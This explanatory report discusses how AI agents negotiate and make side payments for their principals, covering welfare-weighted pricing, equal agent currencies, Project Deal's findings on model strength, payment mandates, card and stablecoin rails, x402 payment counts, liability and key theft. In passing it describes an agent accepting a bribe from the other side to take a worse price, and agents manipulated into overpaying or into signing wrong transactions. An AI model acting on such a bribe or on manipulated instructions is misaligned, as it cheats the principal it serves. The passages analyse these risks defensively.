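The market's organiser could give more weight to a poor party's dollars. With logarithmic utility, a dollar is worth about 2.7 times as much to the poorer boat owner as to the richer one. The two owners' combined utility rises by 0.048 if the extra month sells for $500 and by 0.074 if it sells for $800. The month is worth the same to both owners, so the whole gain comes from moving money to the poorer one. An organiser who cares about total utility would therefore want a high price.

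*Redistribution Through Markets* (Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour, 2021) works out how far such an organiser should go. Each buyer and seller of an indivisible object privately knows how much they value it and how much an extra dollar is worth to them. The organiser wants to maximise total utility, but must give people a reason to report both truthfully and must match every purchase with a sale. In this model, the ordinary market price is not always best. If one side is much poorer than the other, the organiser should charge buyers more than it pays sellers and share the difference among the poorer side in equal lump sums. If inequality within one side is large, it may be best to control the price and ration the trades.

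Both policies have drawbacks. According to a summary from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, desperate sellers accept low prices, which drives down the market price, but holding the price above that level prevents some worthwhile trades. Rationing can also pick the wrong sellers. In the boat owners' case, a minimum price of $850 would stop the sale and leave the poorer owner without the money.

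The theory is also less suited to large payments. In the 2018 version of the paper, Dworczak and colleagues describe their treatment of money as a local approximation. The model assumes that each person trades money for the object at a constant rate, and that wealth matters only when the organiser compares people. It therefore fits the sale of a month better than the sale of a season, where the value of a dollar to the seller changes during the deal.

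A more basic objection from the theory of taxation is that, under certain assumptions, an income tax alone can achieve the best possible redistribution, so there is no reason to interfere with prices. One of these assumptions is that people differ only in their ability to earn. The objection is weaker when the principals live under different governments, since no single authority taxes them all, but then it is unclear who should set the weights. Two agents that bargain in private have no organiser, and an agent that applied welfare weights on its own would be giving away its principal's money. If the weights depended on wealth, principals would also have a reason to look poor, for instance by moving their savings into a company before their agents joined the market.

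### An equal agent currency

Another remedy is to keep the principals' money out of the bargaining. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving every user the same amount of a special currency, which the user's agent can spend in auctions for shared resources such as computing power, access to datasets and priority in a queue. Agents can also use the currency for side payments. In one scenario, two people's assistants want the same holiday accommodation on the same date. One assistant gives way and receives currency from the other, which it can later spend on something its own user cares about more.

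The proposal draws on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's envy test, which a division of resources passes if nobody would prefer someone else's purchases and unspent currency to their own. Suppose two users get 100 tokens each. One user's agent buys a priority slot for 70 tokens and keeps 30, and the other's buys access to a dataset for 40 and keeps 60. If both agents faced the same prices, each could have bought what the other did, so neither user has grounds for envy. If the two boat owners had to bid tokens for the extra month, the richer one could not win just by having more savings.

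The effect of the tokens depends largely on whether people can exchange them for ordinary money. Tomašev and colleagues think this may be possible but would need regulation, perhaps with human oversight. If the richer boat owner can buy tokens, her savings matter again. If nobody can buy or sell them, the tokens are worth only what they can buy in the auctions, and a seller who wants nothing there should refuse them, much as South refused computing hours that it could neither use nor resell. Other credits that an operator issues have the same problem.

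Side payments would also make the token balances unequal over time. Tomašev and colleagues suggest releasing new credits at intervals, but if each release resets everyone to the same balance, a payment received the day before is almost worthless. Adding an equal amount to each balance would avoid that but would let past inequality persist. They also acknowledge that people without agents would be left out, that a fair division can produce less total value than an unfair one, and that more capable agents may bid better with the same budget.

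### Principals with stronger agents

Anthropic's Project Deal is a small test of that last objection. Every agent had the same budget, but agents running on a stronger model got better terms. In two of the project's four parallel markets, each participant had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, or by the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Each difference was more than a tenth of the average price, which was about $20. Opus users also completed about two more deals each.

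The people with the weaker agent barely noticed the difference. Participants rated the two models' deals almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale with a midpoint of 4. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference to its prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices of the people who gave such instructions.

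The participants were volunteers from one company, and Anthropic cautions that the price estimates may be too high if Opus was better at finding promising deals. Both models also date from 2025, so the dollar amounts may not hold for current models. But *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), which simulated consumer purchases with AI agents acting for both buyer and seller, similarly found that users with weaker agents lost significant amounts of money to stronger ones.

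A weak agent can also shrink the surplus. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compared how language models and ideally rational bargainers would negotiate supply contracts. The rational bargainers would agree within two rounds whenever both sides could gain. More capable models realised more of the possible surplus and more reliably avoided contracts that left their own side worse off than no deal. A rich principal might therefore benefit if its poorer counterparty had a better agent, at least when the alternative is a failed negotiation.

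*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two proposed remedies, a baseline agent service for everyone and credentials that would let agents deal only with others of similar ability. It presents neither as easy, and leaves open whether inequality between agents is worse than existing kinds, since agents could also help people against powerful online platforms. Credentials have a further drawback for side payments, because the party that holds a right may be the only one that can sell it, and an agent that refuses to deal with a stronger counterpart then gets no deal. For a large payment, the weaker side would be safer renting a better agent for that one negotiation, provided the fee is small compared with the surplus.

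### When the AI system keeps the payment

In all these cases a person, firm or state ends up with the money, but an AI system might also be the intended recipient. One participant in Project Deal told her agent that it could buy itself a gift for under $5, and it chose 19 ping-pong balls for $3. Anthropic keeps them in its office on Claude's behalf. Claude cannot sell them or stop anyone from throwing them away, so its ownership depends entirely on the goodwill of the people who look after them.

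An AI system could own a payment outright only if it had the legal personality that Hadfield and Koh describe, including the right to sue. Otherwise, a human or a firm has to hold the payment for the system, and the payment is only as reliable as that custodian. A trust might bind the custodian more tightly than a promise, but somebody would still need standing to enforce the trust.

The system must also value the payment. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which language models behaved as though they were maximising expected utility, but also cite researchers who dispute whether the models have stable preferences. If a system asks for $100 in one session and $1,000 in the next, the other side cannot tell what would compensate it. The developer might retrain the system between the agreement and the payment, and the new version might not value what the old one bargained for. The parties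 would have to specify in advance which version, and which of its running copies, is entitled to the money.

Wealth effects could be extreme for a system that starts with no assets, because the first payment would be its entire wealth. The value it places on the first dollar would not be a safe basis for estimating the value it places on the thousandth.

An agent with its own account also has a conflict of interest when it bargains for someone else. Suppose North would otherwise pay South $700 for the berth. North could offer South's agent $50 to accept $550 instead, which would save North $100 and cost South $150. South would need to know about every payment its agent can receive, and would probably do best to forbid any from the other side.

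## Paying in the principals' ordinary money

Most principals value ordinary money almost linearly when the payment is small relative to their wealth. The harder questions are what a payment costs to send, whether the payer can reverse it, and who bears the loss if an agent pays by mistake.

### The berth payment step by step

Suppose the two agents have agreed on $700 for the berth and North pays by card.

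1. North already has a card account with a bank, which has checked who North is. The agent has no account.
2. A manager at North gives the agent authority to pay, for example up to $900 for this berth by Friday. The card network issues a token, which stands in for the card number and can carry limits of its own.
3. South's agent requests $700 through the company that processes South's card payments.
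4. The card network passes the request to North's bank, which checks the token and North's available credit and answers within seconds. An approval reserves the money but does not move it.
5. North's bank settles with South's processor. South usually receives the $700, less fees, one to three business days later.
6. For about four months, North can dispute the charge, for instance if South's ship never left the berth. If North wins, the bank takes the money back from South in what is called a chargeback.

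A bank transfer is simpler because North's bank pushes the money to South instead of waiting for South to pull it. North gives its bank the amount and South's account number, and the bank sends the money after checking that the instruction came from North. North has no right to a chargeback on a transfer it meant to make.

### Mandates and spending limits

When a person types in a card number, the bank can usually assume they want to make the purchase. But an agent may have misunderstood its instructions or been tricked, so payment companies are building ways to prove what the principal allowed.

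Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) authorizes agents' payments through mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what an agent may buy and spend. The seller checks a Checkout Mandate, which covers the purchase, and the payment companies check a Payment Mandate, which covers the money. If the manager is present, they approve the final purchase directly. If not, the manager signs an "open" mandate with limits in advance, and the agent later signs a "closed" one that fills in the details. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires deterministic code, rather than a language model, to check the closed mandate against the limits. It also bars language models from running the screen where the manager signs.

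For the berth, the open mandate could name South as the only payee, set a maximum of $900 and expire on Friday. The closed mandate would then order a payment of $700 to South and include a code computed from the details of this sale. If the agent tried to pay $950 or pay a different firm, the check would fail. AP2's *Payment Mandate* also describes limits on how often an agent may pay and on its total spending. An agent with a budget of $1,000 that has already spent $700 could not pay another $400.

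An operator should test these limits before relying on them. The specification expresses the maximum payment in cents, so a limit of $900 is 90000, but one of its examples gives the maximum as 100.50. The specification does not state a unit for the total budget. Two companies could therefore read the same limit as amounts that differ by a factor of 100.

The maximum can also reveal a principal's reservation price. If North sets it at its reservation price of $900, South's agent could demand $899 after seeing it. AP2 offers some protection because the maximum is in the mandate that goes to the payment companies only after the agents have agreed on a price. But one company may play several roles, so a seller that processes its own payments could learn the maximum and use it in the next negotiation.

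A limit also doesn't prevent bad deals that fall within it. If South's agent tricks North's agent into paying $890 for a berth it could have had for $550, the payment passes every check. *SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, lists misuse under valid authorisation among the main unsolved problems. North could lower the limit to $700, but it would then lose the berth whenever South insisted on more.

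Current models make enough mistakes to justify some limits. Visa (2026) tested 22 models on 15 shopping tasks. Together they failed 42.8% of the runs, and the best model passed 82.2%. The models had to learn through conversation what a shopper wanted, which is harder than paying a known firm for a named berth.

The principal may also change its mind. Andrew Shikiar, head of the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, argues in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that people must be able to withdraw an agent's authority at any time. If North's manager finds a free berth on Wednesday but can't cancel a mandate that runs until Friday, the mandate could still cost the firm $700.

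### The main systems in late 2026

AP2 is still becoming a standard. Google announced in *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* that it was handing over the protocol and releasing version 0.2, which added payments with no human present. The FIDO Alliance (2026) is developing AP2 alongside Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard built with Google to record what users authorised. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the alliance's payments group.

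Mastercard launched Agent Pay, which gives agents their own card tokens (Mastercard, 2025). According to *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026), every Mastercard issuer in Europe could handle these payments by October 2026. Only agents registered with Mastercard can use the system.

Mastercard (2026) then announced Agent Pay for Machines, for frequent small payments between pieces of software. In Mastercard's description, a firm approves a plan and a spending limit, and a program on a blockchain records them. The agent pays suppliers with vouchers that they can verify immediately. The suppliers later submit the vouchers together and receive the currency they prefer. Mastercard guarantees the settlement, so South would not have to worry about whether North could pay, but North would still risk South not giving up the berth.

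Visa's tools include a protocol and a directory that help merchants tell verified agents from other automated traffic. Birch reports that in July 2026 Visa announced live agent payments in Europe with more than 30 banks and merchants. The payments news site PYMNTS reported in *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026) that Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in production and expected the number to double within months. Hobart-Williams (2026), in *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions*, found that payments between businesses looked promising but overall volumes were still low.

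The Machine Payments Protocol (MPP) comes from Stripe, a payment company, and Tempo, a blockchain built for payments. Stripe's *MPP* describes how the protocol fits payment into an ordinary exchange between two computers. An agent asks a server for something, and the server replies with the price and the code 402, which means "Payment Required". The agent authorises the payment and repeats the request with a payment credential, and the server returns the item and a receipt. For card payments, the credential is a token with an expiry date and limits on its use. Stripe's *Machine payments* adds that sellers receive ordinary money even when the buyer pays in stablecoins, and can issue refunds.

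### Fees, speed and finality

These agent systems mostly control who may pay and how much. The fee, the delay and the chance of reversal depend on whether the money moves by card or between banks. For a $700 payment in the United States, the usual figures are roughly these:

| Method | Cost | When South has the money | When the payment is final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card | $20.60, taken from South's receipts | One to three business days | After about four months |
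| Ordinary bank transfer | Nothing to a few dollars | The same day to three business days | After several days, during which North's bank can try to correct an error |
| Wire transfer | $15 to $35 | The same day | When South's bank accepts it |
| Instant payment | Nothing to a few dollars | Seconds, at any hour | At once |

The card figure assumes a common price for online payments, 2.9% plus 30 cents. If North pays t dollars, South receives

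0.971·t − 0.30

South needs $500, so North must now pay at least $515, and the surplus from a $700 payment falls from $400 to $379.40. The deal is still worth making, but one with a surplus of $15 would not be. Endriss and colleagues showed that trade with money reaches the greatest total value, but they assumed that payments sum to zero. With fees, the agents will miss any deal that raises total value by less than the fee.

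The percentage matters most for large payments. A $700,000 card payment would cost about $20,300, while the fee for a wire transfer might still be $30. For small payments, the fixed 30 cents matters more. The fee on $10 is 59 cents, or 5.9%, and the fee on $1 is 33 cents. Below about 31 cents, the fee exceeds the payment, so South would lose money. The fee stays under 5% only if the payment is at least $14.29.

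Agents often want to pay less than that. According to Visa, MPP handled roughly 115,000 payments totaling about $25,000 in its first few weeks, from mid-March 2026. That averages about 22 cents per payment, which is below the fixed fee, although Visa calls the average a fraction of a cent. Stripe's minimum for an MPP payment is 50 cents by card and one cent by stablecoin.

Combining small payments avoids most of the fees. If North's agent owes South's agent 5 cents on 1,000 occasions, separate card payments would cost about $301 in fees, while a single $50 payment would cost $1.75. But South would then have to trust North to pay at the end of the month. Zhang and colleagues object that card systems are poorly suited to frequent small payments because they authorise each one separately. Mastercard's vouchers address this by grouping payments for settlement, and Mastercard's guarantee protects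 the seller until then.

Payment speed is rarely a problem for a berth agreed a week in advance, but it matters if South's ship has to leave within the hour. A card payment would be approved in time, but the money would arrive later. An instant transfer would deliver the money in time. Banks in the euro area must offer transfers that arrive within ten seconds, for no more than they charge for ordinary ones.

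Once South's ship has given up the berth for the day, South cannot get that day back, but North could still dispute a card charge months later. South receives $679.40 from a $700 card payment, so a risk-neutral South should refuse the deal if it thinks the chance of a successful chargeback is above about 26%. An instant payment is final once it arrives, which protects South, but North has to sue if South keeps both the money and the berth. Bank escrow can protect both sides, but it adds another fee and another party to trust.

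### Paying someone who is not a merchant

Most of the new systems assume that a customer is buying from a shop, but the recipient of a side payment may not be one. South, for example, may have no website, no card processor and no wish to sell berths regularly.

AP2 calls every payee a "Merchant", but its definition requires only an identifier and a name. South could qualify by describing the surrender of the berth as an item for sale, signing an offer at $700 and hiring a payment processor. The current version has no way for one shopping agent to pass its mandate to another, so if North's agent hired a specialist agent to negotiate, North would have to authorize the specialist directly.

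MPP would also work if South had a Stripe profile and a server that could confirm the sale. The server would quote $700, accept North's payment and return a receipt that the port recognises. Agent Pay for Machines is the closest match for the berth sale. Mastercard expects agents to sell services to each other, and one of its examples is a logistics agent that reserves access to a loading bay. North and South would still both have to join the system. *AI agents are shopping like never before* (Roberts, 2026) reports that agents can use ordinary Agent Pay for more than shopping, including to pay parking tickets.

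A bank transfer needs none of this, because any account holder can pay any other. North's agent can prepare the transfer and leave a manager to approve it in the bank's usual software. For an occasional payment of $700, a minute of the manager's time costs less than a card fee of more than $20. The manager's approval also protects North if somebody has manipulated the agent, provided the manager checks the account number and the price.

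Managers can't approve every payment when the agents make hundreds a day. Some banks let approved software start transfers automatically, and companies can be licensed under European law to do this on a customer's behalf. A Payment Mandate can name which of these companies the agent may use. AP2 first focused on payments that the seller pulls, such as card payments, but version 0.2 also supports payments that the buyer pushes.

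Card networks have reason to want to keep this business. *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes Visa and Mastercard as competing to set the rules for how agents get permission to pay business invoices. Members from both companies also chair the FIDO payments group, so a firm that prefers bank transfers should check how well the eventual standard supports them.

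### Who is bound and who bears a loss

An agent cannot itself owe anything, but the law can hold its principal to the bargains the agent makes. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that every US state except New York has adopted, electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. A federal law also protects contracts made by electronic agents, if the agent's action is legally attributable to the party it would bind.

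In 2020 Singapore's highest court upheld contracts that trading programs had made at about 250 times the market rate. A fault on the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine had caused the programs to exchange ether for bitcoin at that rate in 2017. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2, the trading firm that had gained from them, sued. The court held that Quoine had no right to undo them. To decide whether B2C2 had knowingly exploited a mistake, the court looked at the state of mind of the person who had programmed its software. That approach suits a program that follows fixed rules, but it gives less guidance when a language model makes an offer that no programmer foresaw.

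If North told its agent to stop at $650 and the agent promised $700, North would therefore probably owe the $700, at least if South had no way of knowing about the instruction. North would have a stronger case if the agent had shown South a mandate with a limit below $700.

Suppose a thief sends North's agent a forged message with a new account number, and the agent sends the $700 there. Under US commercial law, a business generally bears the loss on an unauthorised bank transfer if its bank followed, in good faith, a reasonable security procedure that the two had agreed on. The agent used North's real credentials, so North would probably lose the money unless it could recover it from the thief or the company that supplied the agent.

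US consumers have more protection, because the law limits their losses from unauthorised electronic transfers. But a transfer usually counts as authorised if the consumer gave the sender access to the account and has not told the bank to stop allowing that sender's transfers. It is unclear whether this exception covers an AI agent that has gone wrong.

Visa acknowledges that responsibility for an agent's mistake could fall on the user, the platform that ran the agent, the company that built the model or the merchant, and that there may be no clear legal precedent. Chargeback rules also rely on a single identifiable order, which may not exist if the money has passed through a chain of agents.

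Mandates help provide evidence in a dispute. According to *Protocol Deep Dive*, a secondary account, the first version of AP2 aimed to place each loss on a user, merchant or card issuer, and distinguished wrong purchases the user had approved from those the user had not. Version 0.2 specifies how to check the signed records in a dispute but leaves it to others to decide how the dispute is resolved. EMVCo, the card industry's technical standards body, is developing a way for banks and merchants to see what a consumer authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). Until rules on liability are settled, two firms whose agents deal regularly should agree in writing who pays for an agent's error.

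### Principals with different currencies

Suppose South keeps its accounts in yen and a dollar buys ¥150. South's reservation price is then ¥75,000, and North's $700 is worth ¥105,000. At a fixed exchange rate, twice as many dollars buy twice as many yen, so the conversion preserves linearity. But the bank or card company may keep 1% to 3% of a $700 payment, or $7 to $21, and the rate can change before the money arrives.

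If the exchange rate has an annual volatility of 10%, which is typical for major currencies, the value of $700 in yen will typically move by about $6 over two days and $20 over a month. Neither movement would spoil this deal. If the agents had agreed on $510, though, South's gain would be only $10, and a typical month's movement of about $15 could eliminate that gain.

South bears this risk if the agents fix the price in dollars, and North bears it if they fix the price in yen. Paying immediately removes most of it. For a large payment due months later, either firm can buy a forward contract, which fixes the exchange rate in advance. The agent's spending limits also have to be in the currency of the payment. A $900 limit in an AP2 mandate does not permit a payment of ¥105,000, even though that is worth only $700, so North's manager would have to sign a separate limit in yen.

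Paying in ordinary money can also be impossible across a border. South's government may restrict payments in foreign currency, or South's bank may have lost its links to banks abroad. The agents would then need a medium that can reach South without passing through those banks, even if both principals would value the dollars.

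## Paying in stablecoins and other cryptocurrency

A cryptocurrency payment changes the entries in a blockchain, a record that many computers keep and update under shared rules. No bank has to approve the payment, so it can reach South even if South's bank has lost its connections to foreign banks. But South receives tokens instead of dollars, so it has to consider what they will sell for, who could freeze them, and what happens if someone steals the key that controls them.

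### Keys, wallets and final transfers

A wallet is software that stores a private key, which is a very large secret number. The wallet uses it to calculate a public key, and uses the public key to calculate an address, which works like an account number. The system is secure only as long as nobody can work backwards from the public key to the private one. If North pays South 700 tokens, the payment goes through these steps:

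1. North's agent writes an instruction with both firms' addresses and the amount.
2. The wallet signs the instruction with the private key. Only someone with that key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it.
3. The agent, or a company acting for it, sends the signed instruction to the network and pays a small fee known as gas.
4. The network's computers check the signature and North's balance, then add the payment to a block, which is a batch of transactions.
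5. Each later block makes the payment harder to undo, until South can treat it as final.

Bitcoin adds a block about every ten minutes, and people who receive large sums often wait for six blocks. Ethereum, the largest blockchain for smart contracts, takes about 13 minutes to make a payment final. Base, a cheaper network that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase runs on top of Ethereum, shows a payment within seconds. South is relying on Coinbase, however, until Ethereum has a final record of the payment. Any of these is fast enough for a berth agreed a week in advance.

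Agents can get access to a blockchain more easily than to a bank account. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, points out that a software agent in traditional finance must open an account and pass identity and money-laundering checks, while any program can control a blockchain address. Gong does not conclude that blockchains are safer.

North can build spending limits into the payment system itself. A token's program can cap what an agent may transfer from its principal's address, as Zhang and colleagues describe. The wallet can also be a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that checks each payment against rules such as a limit on total spending. These limits hold even if someone takes over the agent, as long as the agent cannot change them.

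But anyone can look up the balance of an address, so a wallet that holds $900 could reveal North's reservation price, just as a visible spending limit could. North can avoid this by keeping the money at an unrelated address until the agents have agreed on a price, then moving only $700 to the wallet.

### An x402 payment, message by message

The most widely used system for blockchain payments by agents is x402, which Coinbase launched in May 2025. The Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts open software projects, announced in July 2026 that a new foundation had taken charge of x402. The new foundation's 40 members include Visa, Mastercard, Google and Stripe. Like Stripe's MPP, x402 uses the web's 402 code, "Payment Required".

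Most x402 payments are in USDC, a stablecoin that its issuer, Circle, promises to redeem for one dollar. Under the *x402 Specification v2* and the sequence that Coinbase describes, the berth payment would go like this:

1. North's agent asks South's server for the berth.
2. The server replies with the code 402 and a list of acceptable ways to pay. Each entry includes a network, a token, an amount, South's address and a time limit. The amount is in the token's smallest unit, a millionth of a dollar for USDC, so $700 appears as 700000000.
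3. North's agent chooses an entry and signs an authorisation for that amount. The authorisation has a start time, an expiry time and a random number that prevents anyone from using it twice. The agent then repeats its request with the authorisation attached.
4. South's server forwards the authorisation to a facilitator, a company that deals with the blockchain for sellers.
5. The facilitator checks the signature, North's balance, the amount, the times and the match with South's terms. It also simulates the transfer, then tells the server whether the payment is valid.
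6. The server does the work that North is paying for, such as preparing the port's transfer form.
7. The server asks the facilitator to settle the payment. The facilitator submits the authorisation to the blockchain and pays the gas, and the USDC contract moves the tokens.
8. The facilitator sends the server a transaction number.
9. The server sends North's agent the form and a confirmation of payment.

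The facilitator cannot change the amount or the recipient, because the signature covers both, and according to Cloudflare it never holds the money. The check in step 5 does not reserve the tokens, so if North's agent spends them elsewhere before step 7, the settlement fails after South has done the work. South should therefore not give up the berth until it has the transaction number from step 8. North risks paying for a form that never arrives. It has no chargeback, though a smart-contract escrow can reduce that risk.

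The protocol also has no message for negotiating a price. The seller names a price and the buyer either pays or declines, so the two agents have to agree on $700 beforehand. Coinbase describes a variant in which the buyer authorises a maximum and the seller charges for what the buyer used. That suits metered services, but if North authorised $900 for the berth, South could charge the full amount.

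*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) estimates that gas, the network fee, averaged well under a cent for x402 payments on Base. The card fee for the berth payment is more than $20. The larger cost of paying in tokens is usually conversion. If North pays 0.5% to buy the tokens and South pays 0.5% to sell them, the total is about $7.

x402 does not require a token. Circle notes that any payment method can work if it produces something the seller can verify, and the specification allows for ordinary currencies and bank networks.

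### Stablecoins, bitcoin and the $700 price

A stablecoin normally trades very close to a dollar, so a principal that values dollars linearly will also value stablecoins linearly, as long as it can convert them cheaply. Bitcoin has no issuer and no fixed value. Its changing price matters little if North sends $700 worth and South sells it at once, but it matters a great deal if the agents fix the number of coins when they make the deal and North delivers them later.

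Suppose they agree on an amount of bitcoin worth $700 today. If the price falls by more than 28.6% before delivery, the payment is worth less than $500 and South would have done better to keep the berth. If the price rises by more than 28.6%, the payment costs North more than $900. In either case, one firm has a reason to back out.

Bitcoin's annual volatility has often been around 50%. With volatility σ and a delay of t years, the value of the payment typically moves by about

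700·σ·√t

The table also shows the chance that the value at delivery will be outside $500 to $900, under the standard assumption that percentage price changes follow a bell curve.

| Delay | Typical move | Chance of being outside the range |
|---|---|---|
| One day | $18 | Negligible |
| One week | $48 | About 1 in 8,000 |
| One month | $100 | About 1 in 20 |
| Three months | $175 | About 1 in 4 |

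The standard assumption understates the risk of sudden falls. In the first week of December 2026, bitcoin lost about a quarter of its value, according to 凤凰网's *AI加密安全担忧冲击币圈* (2026), a Chinese report based on the news site CoinDesk. With a steady volatility of 50%, a weekly fall that large should happen about once every thousand years. The reported figures imply that $700 of bitcoin at the start of the week was worth about $490 at the lowest point, below South's reservation price. Tangermann (2026), in *Bitcoin Has Collapsed Spectacularly as Fear Spreads of AI Cracking Its Cryptography*, put the loss since early September at over 40%, so a $700 payment fixed in bitcoin then would leave South with less than $420.

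As with exchange rates, a price near the edge of the range leaves less room for changes in the currency's value. Bitcoin often moves by 2% in a day, which is enough to eliminate South's gain at a price of $510.

The simplest remedy is to fix the price in dollars and calculate the number of coins at payment. South then bears only the risk that the price changes between payment and when it can sell the coins. But if both firms can use a stablecoin, bitcoin offers little to justify the extra work. Asking the agents which currency they prefer would not help, because a language model's stated preference is no evidence of what its principal can use to pay a crew.

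### How much agents have paid this way

When the x402 project released the second version of its protocol in December 2025, it said it had processed more than 100 million payments in a few months. To investigate what such counts mean, Ling and colleagues collected the payments that known facilitators had submitted on Base over the 280 days up to 23 June 2026. They found 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million in total, an average of 32 cents each.

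They then traced where the paying wallets got their money and where the recipients sent it, and sorted the payments into three groups:

| Group | What the blockchain shows | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | A wallet pays itself, or the money never leaves a closed set of wallets | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| Internal | The payer and recipient belong to one linked cluster, for example because the same source funded them | 63.8% | 16.8% |
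| Unattributed | The recipient is outside any cluster linked to the payer | 15.0% | 29.1% |

Almost all the fictitious payments came from three wallets that paid themselves 27 million times in November 2025 and then stopped within two seconds of each other. In the largest internal cluster, one funder supplied 337 wallets with $40 or $50 each. Those wallets made 31.6 million payments to one recipient, which returned more than 98% of the money to the funder.

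Someone might do this because public rankings list services by number of payments, and because the prices of some tokens depend partly on reports of high activity. It is also cheap, because the facilitators pay the gas. Ling and colleagues estimate that reproducing all 136.7 million payments would cost only about $356,000. When the largest facilitator began to charge a fee on 1 January 2026, the number of payments began its longest and deepest decline, though some of the big clusters were shutting down at about the same time.

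Only $187,861 demonstrably went from an apparently independent payer to a service that Ling and colleagues could name. They treat this as the lower bound on genuine commerce. Their upper bound is $20.3 million, which includes every payment not provably fictitious. The gap is wide because the blockchain does not record whether anyone delivered a service. An internal cluster might be a company's own ledger for real customers, and the lower bound counts only services in one public catalogue. If North paid South $700 through x402, the payment would be genuine but would probably fall in the unattributed group, because South has no reason to list its berth in the catalogue.

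*Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026) reports a similar count by TRM Labs, a blockchain analysis company, which found 198.9 million payments worth $52.7 million on Base, Solana and Polygon since May 2025. These totals are higher than the Base figures mostly because they include the other two networks. Ling and colleagues also counted 49.5 million payments worth $9 million on Solana, which brings their total to 186.2 million payments worth $53.2 million. TRM's count covers a longer period but has a slightly lower dollar total, so the two teams must have identified x402 payments somewhat differently.

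They also define genuine activity differently. TRM removed wallets that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. As Hodge describes them, these filters don't trace who funded the buyers, so a recipient paid by 337 wallets under one owner could pass as a seller with 337 customers. The method of Ling and colleagues is better at catching such circular payments.

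TRM then estimated how much of the remaining commerce came from AI agents rather than ordinary scripts. Its looser test counted any payer whose payments were small and varied in size, which gave a share of 7.5%, or about $1.9 million. The stricter test also required activity over several months and either an entry in a public registry of agents or payments to more than one seller, which reduced the share to 0.6%, or about $150,000. Hodge acknowledges that both tests would miss an agent that keeps buying the same service at the same price.

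Neither count contains evidence that agents use x402 for negotiated side payments. Two firms can still make such a payment, since each needs only a wallet and a way to convert the tokens. But because use is low, few of South's suppliers will accept the tokens, so South will probably have to sell them.

### Redemption, freezes and the law

A stablecoin is worth a dollar only if people trust the issuer to redeem it. Circle generally redeems USDC only for businesses that have an account with it, and other holders sell their tokens on an exchange. In March 2023, Circle revealed that $3.3 billion of its reserves were in Silicon Valley Bank, which had just failed. USDC fell to about 88 cents over the weekend, then recovered after the US government guaranteed the bank's deposits. At 88 cents, a payment of 700 tokens would have been worth $616, still enough for South, but a payment of 550 tokens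 would have been worth only $484.

An issuer can also freeze tokens. The USDC contract lets its issuer, Circle, block an address so that the tokens there cannot move. Circle did this in 2022 to addresses that the US Treasury had sanctioned for their links to Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. A freeze can make even a final payment useless to South, and unlike a chargeback, it does not return the money to North. South should therefore check before the deal that the issuer has not blocked either address.

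TRM found that 99.6% of the value of x402 payments was in USDC, so nearly all of that value depends on one issuer, Circle. A single common token makes bargaining easier, because both sides know what it is worth and can sell it in a large market. But if Circle had another banking problem, every agent holding USDC would have reason to sell at the same time, so a firm that keeps large balances should have a second way to pay.

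Stablecoin holders have some legal protection. In the United States, the GENIUS Act of 2025 requires issuers to hold at least a dollar of cash, short-term government debt or similar assets for every dollar of tokens, and to publish monthly reports on these reserves. Issuers must also be able to freeze tokens when lawfully ordered to, and they may not pay interest. The law takes effect no later than January 2027. In the European Union, anyone who holds an authorised stablecoin tied to a single official currency may redeem it from the issuer at face value at any time. South's rights therefore depend on where it is based and which token it accepts.

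Using a token doesn't exempt the principals from other laws. If South's bank lost its foreign links because of sanctions on South, paying South in USDC would probably also be illegal for North. Exchanges and similar companies may also have to pass on the names of the payer and the recipient under an international standard called the travel rule.

These checks are harder to make when agents pay each other. Hodge notes that an x402 payment goes from the agent's signature to the blockchain without human review, so there is no natural point to hold a suspicious payment. The payments are also too small to trigger checks for large sums, and too numerous for checks on frequent transfers to be useful.

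One answer is to build the checks into the payment itself. *Compliance-Aware Agentic Payments on Stablecoin Rails* (See and Tan, 2026) describes a prototype in which a program checks each payment for sanctions and for the source of the money. A payment that passes settles at once. If the amount requires more evidence, a compliance agent can propose paying part of it immediately and holding the rest in escrow until the buyer explains where the money came from. See and Tan work for Singapore's central bank and its media regulator but wrote in a personal capacity. Their two demonstrations do not show that any regulator would accept the system.

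Splitting a payment in this way could leave South worse off. If $400 of the $700 arrives now and North never produces the evidence for the rest, South has received only $400 for a berth worth $500. It should keep the berth until it has received at least $500, and preferably the full $700.

### Stolen keys and thin markets

Anyone who has the private key can spend the tokens, and no bank can cancel the payment. North should therefore give its agent a wallet that holds only what the current deal requires, and keep its main funds under a different key that the agent cannot access. If a thief copies the agent's key, North loses at most $700.

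A thief can steal cryptocurrency without the private key by tricking the owner into signing the wrong transaction. In February 2025, attackers took about $1.5 billion in ether from the exchange Bybit after tampering with the web page its staff used to approve transfers. The staff signed a different transaction from the one on their screens. An agent can be tricked the same way if it signs whatever another program gives it, so its wallet should first check that the recipient and amount in the final message match the terms of the deal.

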